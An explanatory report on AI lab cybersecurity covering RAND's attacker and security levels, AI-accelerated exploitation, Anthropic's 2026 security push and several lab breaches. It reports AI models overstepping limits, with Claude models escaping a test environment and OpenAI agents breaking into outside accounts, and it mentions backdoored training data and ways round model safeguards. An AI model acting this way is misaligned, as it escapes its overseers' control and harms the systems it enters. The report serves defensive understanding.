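# Cybersecurity at AI labs: why it needs continual investment and how "best in class" defences are assessed

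## What does an AI lab have to protect, and from whom?

Cybersecurity at AI labs means keeping people from stealing, copying or tampering with what a company needs to build and run its AI models. It matters most at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are among the most capable. Like any large firm, these labs hold emails, payrolls and customer records. They also hold a few files that are very expensive to produce and that a thief could use almost immediately.

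Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). For that study, RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. RAND's successor study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the scheme from the models to the research behind them.

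### The weights

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and a comparatively small program that combines them. Training starts with weights that produce gibberish and adjusts them repeatedly until the model answers well, so whatever the model has learned is stored in the final weights.

RAND concentrates on this file because it contains the result of all the expensive computing, data and engineering that went into the model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and may be able to work it out from how the file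 is organised. These figures date from 2024, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using a stolen one is why the weights come first on most lists of what to protect.

A lab cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. The theft leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice for some time, and the thief can duplicate the file before anyone reacts. The lab also cannot cancel the copy as it would a password, because the weights work without contacting the lab. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers likewise lose control of weights they publish on purpose. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

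The copy also runs without most of the lab's safeguards, because they operate on the lab's servers and are not part of the weights. When a customer uses a model over the internet, those servers filter and log each request, and staff can close the account. Labs also train models to refuse certain requests, and that training is in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train them further and weaken the refusals. RAND judges that abusing a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

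The file's size does help the defender. Frontier models take up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to spot or block than the transfer of a short document.

### The other assets

Algorithmic insights are much less bulky. They are the methods and know-how that make a model better or cheaper, including ways to design and train it, improve it after the main training run, and run it efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. These methods range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could have leaked through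 an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can't be run but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make models more helpful. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have gained an advantage that compounded with each generation of models. The rival would also have needed chips, data and engineers to use it, so the threat from stolen insights depends much more on who the thief is than the threat from stolen weights does. It also depends on timing, since other researchers may find the same idea within weeks.

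Training data is somewhat less important to keep secret. Much of it comes from the public internet or commercial suppliers, so the lab has less exclusive control over it, as RAND notes. The methods for selecting and cleaning it count as insights. Labs also hold customer data, including the documents, program code and private questions that people and businesses send them. An attacker may want this data even if they have no interest in the model.

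A lab also has to protect the integrity of its models, so that each remains the one its developers meant to build. An attacker who can write to a lab's systems might alter the weights or add material to the training data so that the model misbehaves under conditions the attacker has chosen. The lab would still have the model and might go on selling it. Both RAND studies mostly leave integrity aside and deal with confidentiality, meaning protection against theft and leaks. The two problems sometimes overlap. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that poisoned training data could cause a deployed model to reveal secrets when a trigger appears. Still, a good score on a scale designed for theft doesn't show how well a lab guards against sabotage.

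### The attackers

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. The figures are rough upper limits for each category.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
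| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has less of everything except access | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
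| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top few priorities of the most capable states |

The categories describe operations, not organisations. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a given government could break into a lab therefore depends partly on how high a priority the lab is for it.

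The budgets probably understate what states can do. An intelligence service that has already paid for its tools can reuse them, so one more operation costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND also assumes that the government attacking a lab is foreign and works in secret. A lab would have a much harder time defending itself against its own government if that government were willing to use its powers.

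The experts largely agreed about what attackers in the first three categories can do but disagreed a good deal about OC4 and OC5. Several with national security backgrounds said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The OC4 and OC5 rows therefore rest more on informed judgement than on counted cases, and if the public record is misleading, it probably understates what states can do.

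RAND pairs each category with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level could probably withstand the matching category, though RAND words this more cautiously for SL5. In December 2026, Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments had put both companies below level 3.

### The ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine groups. Most have worked against real targets, though seldom against AI labs. A serious operation usually combines several of them.

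Software flaws let an attacker make a computer run commands that its owner never gave. Many of these flaws are old. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them, are harder to defend against because no patch exists when an attacker uses them. Brokers have offered between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one. An earlier RAND study found that zero-days stayed unknown to outsiders for a median of five years after their initial discovery.

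An attacker with stolen credentials can log in as a legitimate user without exploiting a flaw in the system. In 2012, hackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn, where it had leaked.

Supply-chain attacks reach their victim through the companies, equipment and outside code it relies on. The thieves who stole the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor. AI labs are exposed to these attacks because they use a lot of open-source software. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply-chain attacks as highly feasible for attackers of every strength.

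An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it or whose access somebody else takes over. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, was sentenced to four years in prison for stealing the company's trade secrets before a flight to China. Insiders may not know whom they are helping. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as an ally of a cause the employee already supports, such as more openness at the lab or slower progress in AI. Many insider incidents result from carelessness rather than malice.

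Attackers with physical access can defeat digital protection, including encryption. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office installed keystroke recorders in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

The remaining groups cover attacks on login and encryption systems, ways around those systems (such as finding a forgotten backup copy), weaknesses specific to AI software, and eavesdropping on networks or on the signals that equipment gives off. Spending on defences against one group does not make up for neglecting another, because a bribed engineer can still steal the weights from a lab whose software has no flaws.

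### Layers and tests

Since any single barrier may fail, security teams set up several, a practice called defence in depth. RAND asks for a strict version at its higher security levels, in which each layer should hold even if all the others have failed, because some attackers have many zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). Modest layering can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but one who has fifty may be able to get through every layer.

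Labs test whether the barriers work by paying people to attack them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary distinguishes two kinds of exercise. Its *penetration testing* entry describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features, "typically working under specific constraints", which in practice means a defined target and a fixed period. Its *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attack, under realistic conditions, on an organisation's missions or business processes, which assesses the organisation as well as its systems. A red team imitates a particular adversary and pursues a goal, such as stealing a copy of the weights, by any route the rules allow. A penetration test of a customer website could find no flaws even if a red team could walk into the building. AI companies also use "red teaming" for a different activity, trying to get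 harmful answers out of a model.

### Lab security, misuse filters and copying by answers

That double meaning reflects a wider confusion between lab security and misuse filters. Lab security protects the company's systems and secrets from people who have no right to them. Misuse filters try to stop people who are allowed to use the model from getting help with, say, a weapon or a cyberattack. When a user tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, a filter has failed, but nobody has broken into the lab or stolen the weights. A company can be good at one and bad at the other. But filters depend on security more than the reverse, because a thief with the weights no longer has to get past the filters on the lab's servers.

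Copying a model through its answers falls between the two. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it illicitly to Anthropic's model Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer might also produce, so a per-account limit would not catch much. According to Anthropic, the three labs collected Claude's answers but did not take its weights. They could use those answers to train a different model with some of Claude's abilities.

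RAND nevertheless counts distillation among its 38 vectors, because it covers mimicking a model as well as stealing the file. It also lists model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from a large number of the model's answers. Researchers have recovered a small part of some OpenAI models this way. The experts' opinions on whether anyone could recover a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

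## Why can a lab's security never be declared finished?

A lab's security level depends on its attackers' abilities as well as its own defences, so it can drop even if the defences don't change. Defences that could keep out a criminal gang in January may be inadequate by December for any of four reasons. The gang may have acquired better tools, including AI that finds and exploits software flaws. The lab may have trained a model so valuable that a government now wants it too. The lab may have a new data centre, new suppliers and staff, and AI agents working on its systems. Or the defences may have weakened because somebody granted an exception, postponed an update or forgot to close an account.

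### What a rising risk adds up to

If a lab has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, its chance of avoiding one for four years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.5%, so its chance of at least one breach is about 18.5%. If the yearly chance instead doubles each year, from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 40%, the chance of avoiding a breach falls to 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 41%, and the chance of at least one rises to about 59%. The yearly chances in both cases are invented for illustration.

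| Chance of at least one breach by the end of | Constant 5% a year | Doubling from 5% | Doubling from 2.5%, after a one-off project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Year 2 | 9.8% | 14.5% | 7.4% |
| Year 3 | 14.3% | 31.6% | 16.6% |
| Year 4 | 18.5% | 59% | 33.3% |

In the last column, the lab halves its risk at the start with one big project and then stops. The project helps a good deal, but by the second year the yearly risk is back at 5%, so the project has delayed the rise in risk by one year. To hold the risk at 5%, the lab would have to halve it again every year. Even the constant case assumes that someone maintains the defences.

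### Better tools for attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's previous estimate was a doubling every eight months, or less than a threefold increase each year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends and came close to the limit of what the tests can measure. The estimates are least reliable for long tasks, because only six in the set take an expert eight hours or more.

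AISI also had models attack two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete the attack on the other, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, and the model started with access to them. The results therefore show how far an intruder could get inside a neglected network, which is easier than breaking into a frontier lab.

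Irregular, a security company, tested models against more realistic targets, using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also discovered several zero-days. One of them, in a widely used database system, let an attacker run commands on the server. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and it barely improved at evading detection, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51% for the older model.

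Attackers have begun to use such abilities. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported that the company had, for the first time, seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI developed. By November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Their tools gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of traces, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. That fits Irregular's result on evasion, and it means a lab that watches its systems closely still has traces to detect.

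AI also weakens a defence that used to take attackers time and money to get around. When a security company recognises a piece of malicious software, it sends its customers a signature that blocks it, and the attackers have to build something new. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian state espionage, that automated the rebuilding. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's software and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. The group used ordinary Claude models, not the more capable Mythos ones.

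GreyNoise, which observes attacks through its own network of sensors, followed another campaign almost minute by minute. On 27 August 2026 PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, published a security advisory. Four days later an attacker downloaded the versions of the software from before and after the fix and used AI to compare them, since the changes show where the flaw was. GreyNoise reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to control of a victim's server in just under four hours. The next day hundreds of AI agents launched the full campaign and got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign reached at least 395 organisations in 48 countries, and it worked because they had not installed the available fix.

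Google's wider figures suggest that this pattern is common. Its researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to quick attacks on flaws with known fixes (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

How long a lab has to install a fix is harder to say. Security companies give very different answers, because they count different flaws and start the clock at different moments:

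- CrowdStrike looked at flaws for which somebody had published sample attack code. Attackers exploited 91% of them within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes, as Lagonsin reports in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (2026).
- Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.
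- Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated an average of minus seven days for 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that attackers routinely struck before a patch existed.
- VulnCheck, which keeps a catalogue of exploited flaws, measured a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Its figure includes old flaws that attackers took up years after publication.

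VulnCheck's data also count against the most alarming reading. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the share of exploited flaws already in use by attackers on the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed near 200, much as in earlier years. Most published flaws never appear in the catalogue. The safer conclusion is that a lab may have only days, and sometimes no time, to act on the small minority of flaws that attackers use.

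Even keeping a flaw secret until it is patched may offer less protection than it used to. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a blogger whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw once he knew roughly what it concerned. Schneier also relays the worry that open-source projects can no longer rely on keeping a flaw quiet while they prepare the fix. This is one person's experience, but an attacker could try the same thing with little effort.

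### A more valuable target

A new model can raise the threat to a lab even if attackers have learned nothing new, because it may lead a highly capable foreign state to make the lab one of its top few priorities. The lab would then face OC5 operations on RAND's scale instead of OC4 ones, with ten times the people and a hundred times the budget. It may never find out about the state's decision.

The model a thief would most want may be one the public has never seen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) argues that labs should start by better protecting the models they use internally. Some of these have no safeguards, so that researchers can study their capabilities. Others have had extra training that brings out dangerous skills. A thief who took one would not have to train away its refusals first.

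The theft of a model that can find zero-days does more damage because the thief can use it to attack the next target, perhaps another lab. A stolen copy also goes out of date once the lab trains a successor, which gives a successful thief a reason to come back. The amount worth spending on protection therefore rises as models become more capable, and stopping one attempt gives little assurance that the lab will stop the next.

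### A lab that keeps changing

Assessors can only examine the systems that exist when they visit. A growing lab then adds buildings, machines, software and people, and each addition may give attackers a way in that the assessors never considered.

AI agents are the least familiar of these additions. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps by itself. To be useful inside a lab, it needs access to the lab's code and computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's internal use of agents outgrew access controls and monitoring designed for an earlier scale. It also describes two dangers beyond ordinary theft: the lab's own models might hack their way out of its systems, and outsiders might misuse its models, or other companies', to attack it.

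The software around AI models has also become a target. Garrity counted 28 AI product flaws that first became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. The products included tools for building models, spreading work across many computers and running agents. Attackers who got in through one of them, Langflow, collected login credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

A lab's suppliers expose it to risks it can't fix itself. Anthropic's misuse report describes criminals who broke into a software provider and from there extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Even a customer with excellent defences could have lost the data it had entrusted to the provider. A lab can limit what each supplier holds, but it has to review those limits whenever a contract or product changes.

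### Controls that decay

Unpatched software is the easiest kind of decay to measure. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's study reported by Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. That is far too slow against a campaign like the one on PaperCut, which began four days after the advisory. The median covers organisations in general, and a frontier lab ought to do better.

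Old flaws stay useful to attackers for the same reason. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis, reports that about 30% of the flaws newly recorded as exploited had been public for more than a year, and 11% for more than four. Some PaperCut victims had still not fixed two Windows flaws from 2021, which the attacker used to take over their whole networks.

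Standing permissions build up more quietly. They let a person or program into a system at any time, even when there is no work to do there. Each one usually made sense when it was granted, but staff keep their access when they change projects, and anyone who takes over such an account gets all of it. The equivalent for programs is a long-lived token, a string of characters that works like a password and may stay valid for months. Kutscher reports that attackers collect these tokens from software suppliers and use them to break into the systems of the suppliers' customers. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, a criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

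Exceptions weaken a control even when it still looks sound on paper. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training process, though it did not involve theft. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic also traced accidental training on its models' private reasoning to misconfigurations, and in the process found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

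A control can become inadequate while still working as designed. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, but Kutscher describes a kind of hidden access that intruders have kept for nearly 400 days. By the time the victim notices, the logs showing how the intruders got in have been gone for most of a year.

### Anthropic's security push of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic gave three reasons in its account of 31 August. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older controls could not handle, and the company was adding infrastructure so quickly that a security effort of fixed size would fall behind. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research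 where necessary.

Some of the changes dealt directly with theft. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so an intruder who reaches the weights there still has to find or create a permitted route out for a very large file.

Anthropic also made changes to contain an intruder already inside. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder to use one captured machine to reach the rest. Anthropic retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments where its workloads run, and expanded monitoring on individual machines so staff could see unexpected behaviour as it happened.

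Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their previous jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the push overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests, deliberately without their usual cyber safeguards, in an outside company's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to these incidents, but admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence,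 the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several.

Anthropic then paused such tests and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time. It asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, a check that cannot be done once for all future evaluations.

The account is more persuasive about why the work was needed than about how much it achieved. Anthropic does not publish the exit criteria or say how many accounts lost access, so outsiders cannot tell how much the risk fell. Engineers could return to their products once they met the criteria, but the conditions that prompted the push continued, with more capable models, more agents and more infrastructure. At the end of August, weeks after most teams had finished, Anthropic wrote that the need for better defences was even more urgent than it had believed.

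### Whether AI helps defenders more

There are serious reasons to think AI will favour defenders. A software maker can use AI to search its own source code for flaws before release, and a single repair can protect every customer who installs it. An attacker then has to find a flaw that the maker's AI missed. If makers remove enough flaws this way, the yearly risk in the earlier illustration might fall instead of doubling.

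Garrity thinks wider access to strong models is more likely to help defenders for now, and his figures offer some support. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. Newly published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. He adds that these figures are early, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a flaw is published.

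Careful defence still works against AI. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. In the PaperCut campaign, a commercial filter in front of one server stopped the attacker. The attacker gained complete control of the network at only 12 victim organisations, though they did not follow up on every break-in.

After a possible flaw is found, people have to check it, tell whoever maintains the software and agree on a fix, and those steps have not sped up as much as the search. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had produced 23,019 findings in a project to search important software. Garrity could match only 126 of them to entries in the public catalogue of flaws. The others are not necessarily still open, since some may be duplicates, mistakes or flaws that were quietly fixed.

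Automated patching could shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but a lab would still have to install each patch on all its machines and make sure that it didn't disrupt a training run lasting weeks. Google's researchers counted 5,045 published flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, so a lab that installs updates at its old pace falls further behind even if defenders found every one of those flaws. The lab can automate installation too, but it must then protect the installation system as carefully as the model weights, because that system can change the software on every machine.

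Formal verification can offer more lasting protection. Engineers state a property that a program should have, such as never reading memory outside its own area, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program has it. The proof completely rules out violations of that property, which testing can miss, but it covers only one version of the program and relies on assumptions about the underlying hardware and software. Engineers need a new proof when they change the code, and may need to state a new property when they discover a new kind of attack. AI can greatly reduce the effort this takes, but the lab still has to keep doing it.

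Proofs also don't address most of the other ways attackers get in. Kutscher reports that 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with software exploits, and another 11% began with phone calls that tricked employees.

Any advantage for defenders also depends on getting the best models first, and that lead is short. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months. The gap had narrowed when AISI compared models available up to February 2026, although AISI cautions that downloadable models may take longer to match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lab that searches its systems for vulnerabilities with the strongest available model can fix them before most attackers have a comparable model. Within months it will need to search again with a newer model, because its systems will have changed and newer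 models can find more.

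## What have breaches at AI labs shown?

Five security failures at frontier labs have become public in some detail, two at OpenAI and three at Anthropic. At least four began with a supplier, outside software or a simple mistake, and outsiders discovered at least three of the five. Nobody appears to have taken model weights in any of them, although a skilled thief might have left no sign.

### The OpenAI forum, 2023

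In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed upcoming technologies. Digital Trends, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the hacker took details of the company's AI designs but did not reach the systems that hold the GPT code and user data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It decided not to tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had not stolen customer or partner data and it believed the hacker was one person with no ties to a foreign power.

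The public found out about the 2023 OpenAI hack in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did, because two people had spoken anonymously to the New York Times. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) also mentions an employee who warned that future incidents could seriously affect national security. The public still doesn't know how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or how OpenAI noticed.

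A breach at an AI lab can be serious even if no customer data is stolen. Some algorithmic insights fit into a few sentences, and an internal forum is a natural place for staff to share them. Outsiders can't tell whether the hacker got a valuable research idea or little more than talk about new chatbot features.

### Two mistakes at Anthropic, March 2026

In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open at public web addresses. They included a draft blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not yet announced, and internal comparisons of its test results. The files were in Anthropic's content management system, the software it uses to prepare and publish material for its website. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* explains that this system made files public unless staff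 changed the setting. Anthropic had to confirm that the model existed and brought its official announcement forward to 7 April.

Later in March Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. Digital Applied, an agency that quotes the statement on its blog, adds that this leak did not include the underlying model, and that the earlier leak did not include weights, training data or customer information. It is unclear how long either exposure lasted or how many people made copies.

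Although Anthropic is right that nobody broke in, a lab that publishes its own code by accident is in much the same position as one whose code is stolen, because it cannot get the copies back. The exposed code showed, among other things, how Claude Code manages its memory and conversation history during long sessions, which rivals would otherwise have to work out for themselves. Digital Applied considers the code a detailed blueprint for people looking for weaknesses in AI coding agents. An unnamed security researcher cited by Digital Watch thought it would help adversaries catch up with Western labs sooner. Neither claim is backed by a measurement, and a rival would still need a model as good as Claude to get the same results from the tool.

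### Mythos Preview and the contractors, April 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities and offered it only to selected organisations. But a small group of outsiders began using it on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April.

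The group had met in a private online forum. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. To locate the model, they used details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits and trains people for AI work. The breach at one supplier thus helped outsiders misuse the access that Anthropic had given to another.

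Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group used the model regularly, but only for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems.

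On 14 August Anthropic published a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, which described what sounds like the same incident. An outside tip in April had led it to a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which supply people to rate and correct a model's answers. The contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this access was possible for several weeks, and that it included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

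The press accounts and the Risk Report probably describe the same event. Both concern contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April through a supplier's environment, though the supplier detail in the Risk Report comes from a security blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The dates also fit, since 7 to 21 April is exactly two weeks. If the route existed before the model was announced, it would have been open for longer than Mythos Preview was available on it.

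The press accounts and the Risk Report differ on how the access happened. In the press accounts, forum members used a colleague's credentials and worked out where the model was. In the Risk Report, the contractors themselves exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. Bloomberg's source may have known only part of the story, or there may have been two groups. Neither The Next Web nor the blogger connects the Risk Report's incident with the earlier press accounts. This section cautiously counts the two as one event, because a second event would mean that outsiders had reached Anthropic's most restricted model through its suppliers twice in a month.

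These people, whoever they were, could use the model but had not copied its weights, so Anthropic could end their access, which it did in an hour and a half. The episode is more worrying as evidence of how many people suppliers let in. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, and that outside suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted them. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these suppliers.

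### Hacktron's intrusion into OpenAI, July 2026

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers in India, working for the small security firm Hacktron, broke into OpenAI. They disclosed what they found through OpenAI's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. The story came out in September, but the operation began on 23 July, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

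The researchers started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. A flaw in how that software processed uploaded images let them take control of the forum's server. They then used a separate flaw in OpenAI's login system to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, and an employee's account was connected to the company's private code. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the whole operation took less than 72 hours.

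The researchers proved their access by having Codex propose a harmless change to the internal code, and they avoided looking at sensitive information. OpenAI fixed its login flaw about 14 hours after receiving their first report, cancelled the affected sessions and paid them $6,500. Bradbury describes the intrusion as affecting one staff account, while The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers took over several.

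Claude's part in the operation supports the concern that better models can weaken defences that have not changed. The researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8, which found the image flaw but could not produce an attack that worked reliably against the forum software. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and with the new model the researchers had a working attack overnight on the same target through the same flaw.

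Three people working for three days is a much smaller effort than RAND's OC3 category, which allows ten experienced professionals several months. But RAND defined its categories in 2024, and a small team with a strong AI model may now be able to do work that used to need a larger team. Hacktron stopped at the code, so nobody learned whether a hostile intruder could have gone on to reach the weights.

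The researchers could both read OpenAI's private software and submit changes to it, according to Li's *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了”*, a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Read access alone would have been valuable to a thief, since much of a lab's know-how is in its code. The ability to submit changes also created a risk of sabotage. However, a submitted change normally takes effect only once someone accepts it, so a saboteur would still have had to get it past review, for example by disguising it as routine work.

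The employee's Codex account mattered because it was connected to other systems. Hacktron warns that such accounts may also be linked to email, workplace chat and stored documents, so taking over one account may give an intruder access to all of them. Li concludes that companies should guard AI agents' credentials almost as strictly as system administrators' credentials.

### The labs' own models

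OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that came to light in July 2026. The incident involved four accounts on four outside services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real companies' systems during tests. Labs therefore now have to count their own models among the threats they face, alongside criminals, foreign states and insiders.

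### Where the breaches began and who found them

| Case | Where access began | Who found it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's unpublished files, March 2026 | A default setting that staff had not changed | Outside security researchers | Unclear |
| Claude Code source, March 2026 | A packaging mistake | Unclear | Unclear |
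| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractors at suppliers | Anthropic, after an outside tip | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's code, July 2026 | Outside forum software, then OpenAI's login system | Hacktron, which carried it out | Less than three days to get in; about 14 hours from report to fix |

Two of the five cases began with mistakes by Anthropic's own staff, and two with a supplier or a supplier's software. The 2023 intrusion could fit either group or neither. The groups also overlap more than the table suggests, because Hacktron needed the flaw in OpenAI's own login system to get from the forum to the staff accounts.

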